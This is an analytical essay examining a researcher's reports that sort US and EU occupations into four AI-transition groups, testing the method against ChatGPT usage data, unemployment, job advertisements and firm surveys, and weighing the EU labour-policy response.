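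The American report is also unclear about whether ChatGPT use helps determine how occupations are grouped. Richmond presents it as a check on the finished groups, but she also makes it one of the framework's four questions and, in the methods appendix, one of the measures she combines to sort occupations. The European rule does not use it.

### Where small losses go

In the American report, a highly exposed job has higher automation risk if human necessity is weak and the demand offset is "insufficient or ambiguous". A job can reorganize only if human necessity is strong. The European rule is more lenient because it drops this requirement for jobs with small expected losses.

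The invented claims clerk from the earlier example has an expected loss of 0.3% and no need for a human. The clerk has higher automation risk under the American definition but is likely to reorganize under the European rule.

This change moves workers from the automation group to the reorganization group, the same direction as the published gap, and does not affect the other two groups. If the affected occupations employ 4% of European workers, reversing the change would give shares of 18%, 23%, 12% and 47%, each within one point of the American figure.

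That is an inference from how the two sets of results differ. Richmond does not report how many people work in occupations with such small expected losses, and the share could be well under 4%. She also describes her rule in two ways. The text under the European chart includes the exception for small losses, but the appendix on classification omits it and divides all jobs without an expected gain by human necessity alone. If she calculated the 14% using the appendix version, the exception explains none of the gap. The American report gives its rule only in words, so she may already have used a numerical allowance in April without mentioning it.

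A fuller account of the American method would help. The American report promises a technical appendix with more detail and robustness exercises. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides data on ChatGPT use and a data dictionary, but OpenAI does not seem to have published the appendix as of early December 2026.

The new human-necessity labels could have had the same effect as the new rule. For example, Richmond puts linguists in the regulatory category because someone must be accountable for multilingual legal interpretation, which matters more in a union with 24 official languages. If American linguists had no such label, their work could fall under automation in the American results and reorganization in the European ones. The gap would then reflect European institutions, which would be a more interesting result than a change of rule.

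### Which jobs are in the American groups

The two best-known sources of American examples disagree. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), written from an early look at the study, and OpenAI's web summary, published nine days later, give these:

| American group | Axios | OpenAI's web summary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Data entry, bookkeeping, customer service | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders, some bookkeepers and administrative staff |
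| Likely to reorganize | Human resources specialists | Lawyers, accountants, software developers, financial analysts, teachers |
| May grow with AI | Software developers | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, personal financial advisers, some health-care professionals |
| Less immediate change | Teachers, home health aides | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, construction labourers, many food-service workers |

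Developers and teachers change groups between the columns. For developers, the full report is closer to the Axios version, since Richmond lists them among the occupations with the most elastic demand. For teachers, it is somewhat closer to the web summary, since she names them, along with nurses and accountants, as exposed workers whose jobs may remain human-led, which sounds like reorganization.

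OpenAI calls its reorganization examples "plausible" and says the risk group "could include" the jobs it lists, so whoever wrote the summary may have picked illustrations without checking each job's label. That would matter little for a small occupation, but teaching is a large one, and its label affects how well Richmond's explanation of the transatlantic gap works.

### Does Europe's mix of jobs explain the gap?

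Richmond attributes Europe's smaller automation share to its mix of jobs. She says Europe employs relatively more people in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, where work is often physical, tied to a place or limited to a fixed volume of service. The United States has relatively more managers, salespeople and providers of business services that can be delivered online, and lower costs may bring these workers more customers.

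If Europe has more physical work, its group facing less immediate change should be larger, but it is only one percentage point larger. If more American work has responsive demand, the American growth group should be larger than the European one, but both are 12%.

Her explanation accounts better for Europe's larger reorganization group. Teachers and public officials may have tasks exposed to AI, a fixed number of pupils or cases, and a continuing need for a person. If teachers belong in that group, having more of them helps explain why it is larger in Europe. But the examples from Axios place them among jobs facing less immediate change, and that group is nearly the same size in Europe and the United States.

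Her account doesn't explain why the American automation share is higher. She says AI may expand sales in the additional American jobs, which should lead to growth. The difference would make sense if a larger share of American jobs were clerical or routine sales work with little room for new demand, but she doesn't mention this.

The results for the member states differ only because of occupational mix. The share facing less immediate change varies by 34 percentage points between them, and the automation share by only 8. So differences in mix usually have the most effect on the share facing less immediate change, which is nearly equal in Europe and the United States.

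Greece and Latvia have the same share of workers in the growth group and are within one point of each other on less immediate change, yet 17% of Greek workers and only 9% of Latvian workers are in the automation group. Differences in occupational mix alone can therefore produce a pattern like the one between Europe and the United States, and even a larger gap.

Other comparisons make Richmond's version of the explanation less convincing. Luxembourg and Sweden specialize in finance and information technology, the kind of digital business work she associates with the United States, but their automation shares are 13% and 10%, both below the EU average. Greece is the member state that most resembles the United States, within one percentage point of it in all four groups, even though it has one of the EU's smallest shares of information technology specialists.

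The American share of 18% is also higher than that of any member state, where the highest is 16.9%. If job mix explained the whole gap, the American mix would have to be more favourable to automation than the mix in each of the 27 countries. This is possible, but a change in the labels or the sorting rule would explain the gap just as well.

### How to divide the gap into mix and method

Richmond could settle much of this by calculating the results for American jobs with European labels and for European jobs with American labels. She has published only the results for each region's jobs with its own labels. "Labels" here means everything that determines an occupation's group, including the cutoff, the estimates of necessity and demand, and the treatment of small losses.

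Consider an invented example in which each economy has only office support and other work.

| | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Office support, share of employment | 25% | 20% |
| Other work, share of employment | 75% | 80% |
| Office support with the automation label | 48% | 38% |
| Other work with the automation label | 8% | 8% |

These figures reproduce the published totals. The American share is 0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 8% = 18%, and the European share is 0.20 × 38% + 0.80 × 8% = 14%. Combining each economy's jobs with the other's labels fills in the missing results:

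| | American labels | European labels |
|---|---|---|
| American jobs | 18% | 15.5% |
| European jobs | 16% | 14% |

In the first column, replacing American jobs with European ones lowers the share by 2 points while the labels stay the same. In the second row, replacing the labels lowers it by another 2 points. If the labels are replaced first, they account for 2.5 points and the jobs for 1.5. Averaging the two orders attributes 1.75 points of the gap to the mix of jobs and 2.25 to the labels.

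The general formula works the same way with any number of occupational groups. Let *m* be a group's share of employment and *r* the proportion of its workers with the automation label. The gap between the two economies is then:

Σ (*m* in the US − *m* in the EU) × average *r* + Σ (*r* in the US − *r* in the EU) × average *m*

The first sum is the effect of mix and the second is the effect of labels, with averages taken over the two economies. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition.

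Richmond could do this with the roughly 40 ISCO two-digit groups. Her calculation uses American detail within these groups, so Europe's mix of jobs differs from America's mainly between them. She also seems to have done the hardest part already, since the European report mentions comparing the new labels with American ones mapped to European occupations. She would need to apply those mapped labels to Eurostat's employment figures and publish the totals.

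If the EU's automation share with American labels were near 14%, her explanation would be largely right, but at nearly 18%, occupational mix would explain very little. She could then change one part of the labels at a time. Removing the exception for small losses would show the effect of the rule, and restoring the American human-necessity labels would show how much the new judgments about European institutions matter.

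### From "risk" to "potential"

Between April and June, the term "higher automation risk" became "higher automation potential". Richmond also applies the new term to the earlier American result, describing the 18% as an automation potential share.

There was good reason to avoid the word "risk", since Morningstar reported the American finding as 18% of jobs being at a relatively higher risk of elimination, a stronger claim than any Richmond made. The article also applied her remark about reorganization and expansion to those 18%, although she had made it about highly exposed jobs in general. "Potential" conveys more clearly that the label describes what could happen to the work, but it also sounds like a goal to be achieved and obscures who would be harmed.

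OpenAI changed its description of the reorganization group more. In the American report, it wrote that this group "may see declining employment", but in its European web summary it described changes in workflows and skill needs instead. The shift began before June, since OpenAI's American web summary already described the group as likely to reorganize "rather than disappear".

The titles on the website changed in the same direction, from *Modeling an AI jobs transition* to *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity*. Only the American report includes Richmond's warning that automation might eventually make some kinds of output so cheap and abundant that demand could no longer keep up, and employment would fall even in occupations with elastic demand.

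Some of the new wording is more cautious about good news. The American heading "jobs that grow with AI" became "jobs that may grow with AI" in the European list of groups. The European table of selected occupations still uses direct wording for bad news, placing employment agents and customer service representatives under "greater automation pressure".

The reorganization group was already larger than the automation group in the United States, and the difference between the continents is a few percentage points. Press coverage made it sound larger. Electron Libre's *AI Will Transform European Jobs More Than It Will Replace Them* describes a significantly different transition in Europe, marked more by reorganization than by automation.

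The main argument did not change, and in both reports Richmond calls the result a map and declines to forecast job losses.

Richmond's policy advice is less specific to each group in the European report than in the American one. In the American report, she recommends early warning, retraining and help with job changes for workers at higher automation risk. For jobs that will reorganize, she recommends staffing standards, professional guidance and protections for workload, service quality and workers' autonomy. She recommends more capacity and changes to public purchasing and reimbursement for growing occupations, and better measurement and continued monitoring for the remaining jobs. The six European principles mostly apply to everyone: involve workers, improve labour-market data, write national plans, target support, teach basic AI literacy and test what works. Only the principle on targeted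 support refers to particular groups, and it offers the same portable skills, training, career guidance and income support to workers facing reorganization and those facing automation. That makes sense if the boundary between the two groups is as uncertain as the transatlantic comparison suggests. But a nurse whose caseload doubles because AI writes the notes may need a staffing standard more than a training course, and the European principles do not mention staffing standards.

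## Checking the results against European evidence

Richmond has not compared her European groups with data on how Europeans use AI. She made that comparison for the American groups, and its result gives some idea of how much a European one could prove. Her results can also be checked against European studies of firms and job advertisements, but these can't test the distinctions she adds to exposure.

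### How Richmond measured the use of ChatGPT

Realized exposure is the share of an occupation's task time spent on tasks that are exposed and also appear in observed work-related use of ChatGPT. To calculate it for the American report, Richmond linked work-related conversations from consumer accounts in the second half of 2025 to O*NET task categories. She then compared each category's share of the conversations with its estimated share of American working time. A category counted as fully realized if the two shares were equal, and as half realized if its share of conversations was half its share of working time. She capped the score at fully realized so that no task could count for more than the time it takes.

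Suppose an office worker spends 20 hours a week on letters, 10 on record-keeping and 10 on greeting visitors, and AI could help with everything except the visitors. Letters take up 2% of the country's working time but make up 3% of the conversations, so all 20 hours count. Record-keeping takes up 4% of working time and makes up 1% of the conversations, so only a quarter of its 10 hours counts. The two scores are:

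technical exposure = (20 + 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

realized exposure = (20 + 2.5) ÷ 40 = 56%

The comparison uses shares rather than amounts, so the office worker would still score 56% if Americans sent twice as many messages about work in the same mix. The score means that people bring a lot of this kind of work to ChatGPT compared with the other work they bring. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT does 56% of the job or that workers have it open for 56% of the day. Richmond plans to index later updates to the 2025 level so that they can show growth.

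### Use mostly follows exposure

The first two columns of figures in this table are Richmond's. The last column is realized exposure divided by technical exposure, which is the share of exposed time that ChatGPT use has reached.

| American group | Technical exposure | Realized exposure | Realized part of exposed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| May grow with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
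| Likely to reorganize | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond emphasizes that people use ChatGPT about three times more for jobs at higher automation risk than for jobs facing less immediate change. Her figures give a ratio of 3.7. But technical exposure is 3.3 times as high in the higher-risk jobs, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Because the measure counts only exposed tasks, the least exposed group could not have scored above 27.4% even if its workers had used ChatGPT for every task it can help with.

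She adds that the difference holds even where AI can perform similar tasks in less affected jobs. The last column supports this only weakly. ChatGPT use has reached 26% of the exposed time in the automation group and 23% in the least exposed group, and it is highest in the jobs she expects to grow.

The check confirms that people use ChatGPT most for the kinds of work that raters in 2023 judged AI could help with. It does not confirm the split between automation and growth, because realized exposure differs by only 1.1 percentage points between the two.

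More records of ChatGPT conversations would not help much in telling automation from growth, because they don't show how much customers buy or how many people firms employ. For example, staff at two translation agencies could send ChatGPT similar messages and work twice as fast as a result. One agency might keep the same clients and let half its translators go, while the other cuts its prices, wins new clients and keeps everyone.

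Jobs likely to reorganize have technical exposure close to that of the growth group, but their realized exposure is a third lower. Richmond reads gaps like this as a sign that human necessity, demand and institutional friction hold back adoption. She may be right, since a nurse at a bedside, for example, has little opportunity to type questions to an AI.

The gap could also arise because the data cover only consumer accounts. An accountant or lawyer with confidential files may have to use a system provided by their employer, and the data would miss that use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case at OpenAI itself. The median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, counting both ChatGPT and Codex, the company's tool for delegating longer tasks to AI. OpenAI is far from a typical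 employer, but its legal staff show that a job can need a person and still involve a lot of AI.

Richmond's report doesn't make clear whether she also used ChatGPT data to sort the American occupations. If she did, part of the agreement between the groups and the usage data would result from the sorting itself.

### Messages about a job often come from outside it

Richmond did not know the occupations of the people whose conversations she used. She assigned each conversation to the jobs that normally include the task, so a café owner who asked ChatGPT to reconcile the month's accounts added to the score for bookkeepers.

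OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* covers American users whose occupations the company could identify from their business account information. Excluding generic work such as writing emails, 43.5% of their messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. The share ranged from 28% to 77%.

The effect on realized exposure could be large. Suppose a bookkeeping task appears in conversations at half its expected rate, so Richmond would count it as half realized. If 43.5% of those messages came from people who are not bookkeepers, bookkeepers' own messages would reach only 28% of the expected rate.

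Realized exposure is probably too high as a measure of how bookkeepers work, but it may be more useful than this suggests as a warning for them. A café owner who does the accounts with ChatGPT might otherwise have paid someone to do them. This use threatens the occupation more directly than a bookkeeper using ChatGPT to finish early. For the data to serve as a warning, OpenAI would have to report separately on messages from people inside and outside each occupation. It has this information for some American users, but Richmond uses nothing comparable for Europe.

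The movement of tasks between occupations also makes titles a somewhat less reliable way to sort jobs. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), a follow-up study, describes how tasks from other occupations can become a regular part of how people use AI. Jobs could then broaden while their titles stay the same. Richmond's labels depend on fixed descriptions, so an office clerk who takes on market research would still count as an office clerk.

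### American unemployment in the four groups

Unemployment figures might show what happened to jobs, which usage data cannot do. Richmond calculated unemployment rates for her American groups from the monthly household survey that the US government uses for its official rate. She put unemployed people in the group of their most recent job.

| American group | First quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2026 | Change in percentage points |
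|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 3.3% | 3.6% | +0.3 |
| Likely to reorganize | 2.9% | 3.2% | +0.3 |
| May grow with AI | 3.5% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| Less immediate change | 4.5% | 5.1% | +0.6 |

Unemployment rose most in the group that AI should affect least. The rate also rose most there relative to its starting level, by about 13% compared with 9% to 10% in the other groups. Richmond concludes that AI is still difficult to link clearly to the labour market as a whole.

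The three equal increases in unemployment test her groups more directly. If the labels had begun to predict how workers fare, unemployment should have risen more among people at higher automation risk than among those in jobs that may grow. A substantial effect would have been easy to see. If employment in the automation group had fallen by 2% and all those workers had stayed unemployed, the group's unemployment rate would have risen by about two points instead of the 0.3 observed.

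However, AI can reduce employment without raising these unemployment rates. A company that stops replacing people who leave cuts jobs without making anyone unemployed. Some workers who lose an exposed job take a less exposed one, and if they later lose that too, they appear in the table's least exposed group. Others retire or stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate excludes them.

The table groups people by their most recent occupation, so it leaves out young people looking for their first job. This is a serious gap, because hiring fewer beginners is one of the easiest ways for an employer to shrink an occupation. The table could look the same even if AI had made it much harder for graduates to find office work.

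Comparing two quarters also cannot separate the effect of AI on a group from other influences. A weak year in construction or retail would raise unemployment among the least exposed workers regardless of AI. The table is therefore not evidence that AI protects exposed workers, but it is evidence against any claim that the American groups had predicted unemployment by early 2026.

For Europe, Richmond publishes no unemployment figures by group.

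### What OpenAI's country data would allow

In October 2026 OpenAI released data that would allow part of the missing European check. The data accompany OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) and cover the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026. In them, work-related messages from nearly 100 countries are sorted into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials or analysing business data. Chatterji and colleagues, including Richmond, published the dataset under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it.

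She or an outside researcher could adapt the American calculation to a European country roughly as follows:

1. Use the crosswalk to link each ESCO occupation to the O*NET activities it involves.
2. Estimate how much of the country's working time goes to each activity, from its employment figures and the time each occupation spends on it.
3. Compare that share with the activity's share of the country's work-related messages, and cap the result at full realization.
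4. Add up the realized time across each occupation's exposed tasks.
5. Average the scores within each of the four transition groups, weighted by employment.

Unlike Richmond's country figures, the results could reflect more than each country's mix of occupations. Suppose record-keeping takes 4% of working time in two countries but makes up 2% of work-related messages in one and 1% in the other. Record-keeping would be half realized in the first country and a quarter realized in the second, so clerks with the same label would have different scores.

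Rijo (2026), *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decision-making and problem-solving made up 19.4% of Germans' work-related requests in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 21.6% of Americans'. This small difference suggests that Germans and Americans use ChatGPT for similar work. But Rijo stresses that the data show what people ask about, not how much work ChatGPT does.

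A match between the European and American patterns would only modestly support Richmond's groups, because ChatGPT use follows exposure so closely. A more useful test would be whether Europeans also use ChatGPT less in jobs likely to reorganize. If they did, in countries with different professional rules and habits of using company accounts, the low American figure would seem less likely to be an accident of the data.

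The activities are also broad. If the 165 covered all 19,265 tasks in O*NET, each would combine about 117 on average. A check could confirm that AI is used more for office work than for building work, but it could not easily distinguish two office jobs that Richmond puts in different groups. According to OpenAI's data dictionary, a model, rather than a person, classifies each message by whether it is about work and which activity it involves.

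People are also moving some of their work to other tools, which complicates the comparison. Rijo reports that requests in the category that covers programming fell from 12.7% to 8.4% of German work-related use in the year to early 2026, and from 11.7% to 6.7% of American use. On these figures alone, the realized exposure of software developers would fall. Yet Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so developers may have been using AI more while their share of ChatGPT messages fell. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and enterprise accounts, and the company acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

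The user population is changing too. In France and Czechia, the share of messages sent by people aged 35 or older rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Older users may have different jobs from younger ones, so the mix of activities could shift even if nobody changed how they worked.

The spread of ChatGPT to new uses would complicate comparisons over time. Across 74 countries, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work-related requests in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo reports. This spread alone can raise realized exposure, because the cap stops messages about fully realized activities from adding to the score, so it rises when those messages shift to neglected activities. A researcher who found a rise would need to separate the effect of greater use from that of a different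 mix of uses.

The published figures are shares of messages and country rankings, so data on total use would have to come from another source. OpenAI (2026) has defined two broader measures for EU countries, the share of the population that uses ChatGPT and the number of reasoning tokens used by the median subscriber to the paid Plus plan. Reasoning tokens are the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. Neither measure separates work use from private use, so surveys of workers would be a better source.

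### European firms that use AI

In the main text, Richmond supports her approach with one piece of European employment evidence, a March 2026 European Central Bank analysis of a 2025 survey of firms. On average, firms that used AI were not reducing employment relative to firms that didn't. Those that used it intensively or invested in it were more likely to hire.

This evidence counts against the idea that companies which adopt AI quickly shed staff, but it can't be used to test Richmond's four groups because it covers whole firms, not occupations. Suppose a company with 100 employees cuts its clerks from 20 to 15 and adds eight engineers. It now employs 103 people and counts as an AI user that is hiring, even though its clerical jobs have declined as Richmond's labels suggest.

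The survey result does not show that AI caused the hiring, either. Firms that are already growing have more money to invest in new technology and more reason to recruit. Adopters may also take business from their competitors. If a firm using AI hires 10 people while a rival without AI loses 12, total employment falls by two even though the adopter has added staff.

Richmond also cites *Mind the Gap* (2026), in which Alexander Bick and four colleagues compare AI adoption in Europe and the United States. Adoption rates affect when her predicted changes would arrive, but they are little help in deciding which occupations belong in which group. If European firms adopt AI later than American ones, the changes predicted for a given group will take longer to appear in European employment. Stable employment in 2026 would then be weak evidence against her results, and early job losses would be stronger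 evidence for them.

### Job advertisements in four countries

The most detailed European evidence on occupations comes from the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research. In *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 75 million online job advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, posted between September 2018 and December 2023.

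The researchers used a language model to extract the skills that each employer asked for. They then trained a smaller model on 526 hand-labelled skills and used it to sort all four million extracted skills into eight groups, including AI, data, judgment and social skills. The extracted skills agreed with human annotations in about 85% of cases. The researchers also weighted the sample to match official European data on who gets hired.

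The researchers measured exposure with an index that links yearly progress in nine areas of AI to the abilities each occupation requires. Because hiring and technology can influence each other, they tied the index to computer science research that came before the hiring decisions, drawing on ten million publications. Employers' recent choices could not have shaped that earlier research.

Job advertisements increased in occupations that became more exposed to AI, relative to those that became less exposed. The average rise in exposure over the period implied about 9% more advertisements a year. Feimi and colleagues conclude that AI is mostly changing the content of jobs rather than eliminating them.

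Richmond's results are compatible with this conclusion but also with a much less comfortable one. Less than a quarter of Europe's highly exposed employment is in the group that may grow. In an extreme case, advertisements might rise by 50% for that quarter and fall by 3% for the rest:

0.23 × 50% − 0.77 × 3% = about 9%

The average could look favorable even if openings had declined in the occupations where most exposed people work. Feimi and colleagues report the effect of exposure across all occupations, so their result does not show whether this happened. They could check by assigning their occupations to Richmond's groups and estimating the effect for each group.

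The number of job advertisements can also rise while employment falls. A company that loses ten clerks and advertises for five replacements adds five advertisements but ends up with five fewer clerks. The researchers give no separate results for beginners, so their figures cannot show whether European employers have become less willing to hire young people.

The dates limit the comparison further. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, after about four fifths of the study period had passed. The researchers therefore mostly measured earlier AI, and firms had little time to reorganize around chatbots before the data ended. The researchers are extending the analysis to 2025, which should make it far more relevant to Richmond's predictions.

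Feimi and colleagues also found that the average yearly rise in exposure increased demand for AI skills by 13.2% and for prediction skills, such as sales forecasting, by 8.6%. It reduced demand for social skills by about 2.5%. Demand for judgment, decision-making and leadership did not clearly change. In the American report, she suggests that jobs which reorganize will concentrate on the tasks that need people. That might imply more demand for communication and teamwork in exposed occupations, the opposite of the fall in demand for social skills that Feimi and colleagues found.

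This doesn't refute Richmond, because she bases human necessity on more than social skills. Someone who signs off a tax return needs judgment and a licence, and the stable demand for judgment is consistent with that. Social skills also still appear in about 87% of all the advertisements. But the decline gives reason to doubt that exposed office jobs will automatically become more personal as AI takes over the analysis. Up to 2023, employers wanted people who could do the analysis with new tools and judge the results.

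### Exposure maps and Richmond's map

Most other maps of AI and European jobs measure only exposure. Richmond's figures for automation potential add the most to them, because her figures for growth and reorganization closely track exposure. Across the 27 member states, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations (100% minus her figure for less immediate change) has a correlation of 0.91 with the share in jobs that may grow and 0.92 with the share in jobs likely to reorganize, but only 0.16 with the share in jobs with higher automation potential.

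Luxembourg is an outlier that strongly influences these figures, but the pattern holds without it. The correlation with growth falls to 0.80, and the correlation with automation potential is 0.18. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so some relationship between them is unavoidable. Still, a country's exposure alone predicts its growth share quite well and its automation share hardly at all.

Sweden would rank above Germany and Italy on an exposure map (59% highly exposed, against 56% and 49%), but it has the smallest automation share of the three. The two measures differ because exposure indices give high scores to very different kinds of work. In the index that Feimi and colleagues use, clerical support workers and professionals are the two most exposed broad occupational groups. Clerical workers score about two standard deviations above people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners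 and labourers. Richmond's other two measures are meant to separate highly exposed groups that do different work.

The following table compares her report with three other studies that cover European jobs.

| Study | What it measures | Main result for Europe | Where it differs from Richmond's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond | Exposure, human necessity and demand in 27 member states | 14% of workers have jobs with higher automation potential | |
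| Murugan and colleagues | Exposure in 141 countries, with scores from the International Labour Organization | Luxembourg is the most exposed country | Luxembourg is slightly below her EU average for automation potential |
| Garg and colleagues | Tasks that technology could take over or reduce, judged for 124 economies | Rich countries have similar rankings of exposed occupations | Scores for the same occupation can differ between countries |
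| Feimi and colleagues | Exposure and job advertisements in four countries | Advertisements increased in exposed occupations | She expects gains in less than a quarter of exposed employment |

The three other studies reach similar results to Richmond's where their methods overlap with hers. Luxembourg ranks highest for exposure under different scores, and clerical and professional work are highly exposed whichever index researchers use. Her American scores are therefore unlikely to have badly distorted the broad contrast between office work and manual work.

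The agreement between exposure maps should not make anyone more confident in Germany's 17% or Sweden's 10%, because those figures depend on her estimates of human necessity and demand, which none of the other studies measures. They could be right, and they may be the most useful figures in her report for a government that already knows how exposed its workforce is, but they have the least European evidence behind them.

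The advertisements do point to one difference between countries that Richmond's method cannot capture. In information and communications technology, employers asked for at least one AI, data or prediction skill in 55% of German advertisements in 2023, compared with 78% in Luxembourg. In finance, the figures were 34% and 62%. Part of the gap may exist because German banks hire for a different mix of jobs. The rest would mean that employers in the two countries want different skills from people in the same occupation, even though Richmond gives those people the same label.

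## Using the report in European employment policy

Richmond's policy advice takes up one page. She wants governments and employers to design measures with workers, expand the EU's AI Observatory, write national readiness plans, support people whose jobs change most, teach everyone basic AI literacy and run trials. She calls these six principles preliminary and proposes no budget, deadline or draft law for any of them.

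She also promised to turn them into concrete recommendations over the following months. OpenAI repeated the promise in its web summary but had not added any recommendations there by 9 August 2026. The EU and its member states already do part of what the six principles call for.

### A say for workers

In some countries workers already have a formal say in how employers introduce AI. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026), a brief from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, cites Germany, where works councils decide jointly with management on new technology, and Denmark, where government, employers and unions govern the labour market together.

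The strongest EU-level rights cover only people who find work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Under the Platform Work Directive, these workers can learn how automated systems make decisions about them, and they can contest important decisions and ask a human to review them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

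The GDPR and the AI Act also protect other employees, but with gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that a system can satisfy every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI.

The Commission plans to fill such gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. On 30 November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, schedule or assess work). The Commission does not appear to have proposed the act as of 5 December, so the best guide to its content is the consultation that closed on 28 September.

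According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the Commission used that consultation to ask about making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. It also asked about health and safety, subcontracting, enforcement, and skills and social dialogue during digital and green transitions. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, notes that the Commission may not propose new measures in all five areas. The Commission had not decided between a single directive and several laws when the law firm DLA Piper wrote *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

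After a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text. If the text were a directive, member states would then have to write it into national law. They had two years to do this for the Platform Work Directive.

### What unions and employers want

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) told the Commission in January that it wants binding EU legislation on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano propose that employers assess a system's risks before and during its use, that the law ban intrusive surveillance, and that unions bargain over the system's design. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before employers install it.

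The report cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. This supports Richmond's first principle, although three firms are too few to show that the result would hold across Europe.

Employers' organizations made up 22 of the 34 European bodies that replied to the Commission's first consultation. In a survey of small and medium-sized companies reported in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), 42% use AI or algorithmic management, most of them in a limited and experimental way. Only 2% fully automate decisions, and high costs and skill shortages hold back wider use.

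A small firm trying out a scheduling tool could reasonably object to a long risk assessment, especially if it already has to follow the GDPR and the AI Act. But 36% of the companies that use these tools, or about 15% of all those surveyed, monitor performance with them. Aloisi and De Stefano report that Eurofound associates such monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. So there is a good case for stricter rules on monitoring than on planning deliveries.

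Richmond's four groups are little help in writing rules on software that manages workers, because employers can use it even in jobs that AI cannot do. A warehouse worker who lifts boxes probably has low technical exposure and belongs in the group facing less immediate change, but the employer may still use software to time every trip to the shelves. A government that focused on the 14% in the automation group could overlook this worker.

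Physical workers may also face safety problems that the four groups don't reflect. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. In May 2026, EU lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, to remove machinery from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to separate rules on machinery.

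### An observatory that starts with investment

The AI Observatory that Richmond wants to expand is part of the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's 2025 plan to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services. The Commission intends it to develop indicators of AI's impact and analyse how AI is changing labour markets, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance*. The Observatory's first task is to track public and private investment in AI. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published any labour-market analysis.

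Policymakers can learn little about jobs from investment figures, because a new data centre raises a country's AI investment whether or not its bookkeepers use AI. Richmond wants live data that connect occupations, skills, vacancies, wages, training and moves between jobs, which would take much more work than the observatory's first task.

Other bodies already do parts of this work. Germany's labour ministry has its own AI observatory, and the French project LaborIA studies how AI changes the need for retraining. The Commission has launched a separate European Skills Observatory to identify skills shortages, as the Joint Research Centre's *European Skills Observatory* (2026) explains. The new contribution would be to combine such sources, so that a fall in vacancies for one occupation appears beside that occupation's wages and AI use.

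The Commission has also committed to setting up a high-level expert group on AI and the labour market. The group is to write long-term scenarios and identify better early-warning tools. In October 2026, Goodger and Wierzbicka still described the group as a commitment. They also want the EU to have a permanent unit modelled on Britain's AI Economics Institute, with dashboards instead of infrequent reports.

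They would put the unit in the Commission's employment department. That seems sensible, because the AI Observatory belongs to a strategy for spreading AI, and officials who promote a technology may be slow to publicize its drawbacks. The union federation industriAll Europe objects to relying on either body. Its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Barthès, said of the observatory plan that "Monitoring is not enough" and called for binding rules.

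### National plans and who would get support

Several governments have AI strategies that address employment. Denmark's, updated in 2024, covers ethical use, workforce competitiveness and AI in public services. Richmond wants national readiness plans to go further and link AI adoption to skills, employment services, social dialogue and flexicurity, which combines flexible hiring and firing with income support and help finding new work. In most countries this would require ministries that now plan separately to agree on priorities.

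Using a different map could change those priorities. Goodger and colleagues used a 2024 survey of 26 member states to divide highly exposed workers into those AI is likely to help and those it is likely to replace. They share Richmond's concern about Greece and Italy, where they place 34% and 32% of workers in the group likely to be replaced and only 19% in the group likely to be helped.

Richmond picks out Luxembourg and the Netherlands for their large growth shares, but Goodger and colleagues find that both countries have many exposed workers whom AI is more likely to replace. Goodger and colleagues consider whether AI complements a worker, whereas Richmond's growth group depends on whether customers would buy more. Her figures for exposed work without an expected gain, 54% in Luxembourg and 45% in the Netherlands, are closer to their view. A Luxembourg plan that only trained more people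 for growing occupations would therefore be risky.

Richmond's fourth principle covers the automation and reorganization groups, which together contain about 85 million people. Giving each person a €1,000 training allowance would cost €85 billion, compared with €29 billion for the automation group alone. In practice, targeted support would have to be limited to far fewer people than the two groups contain.

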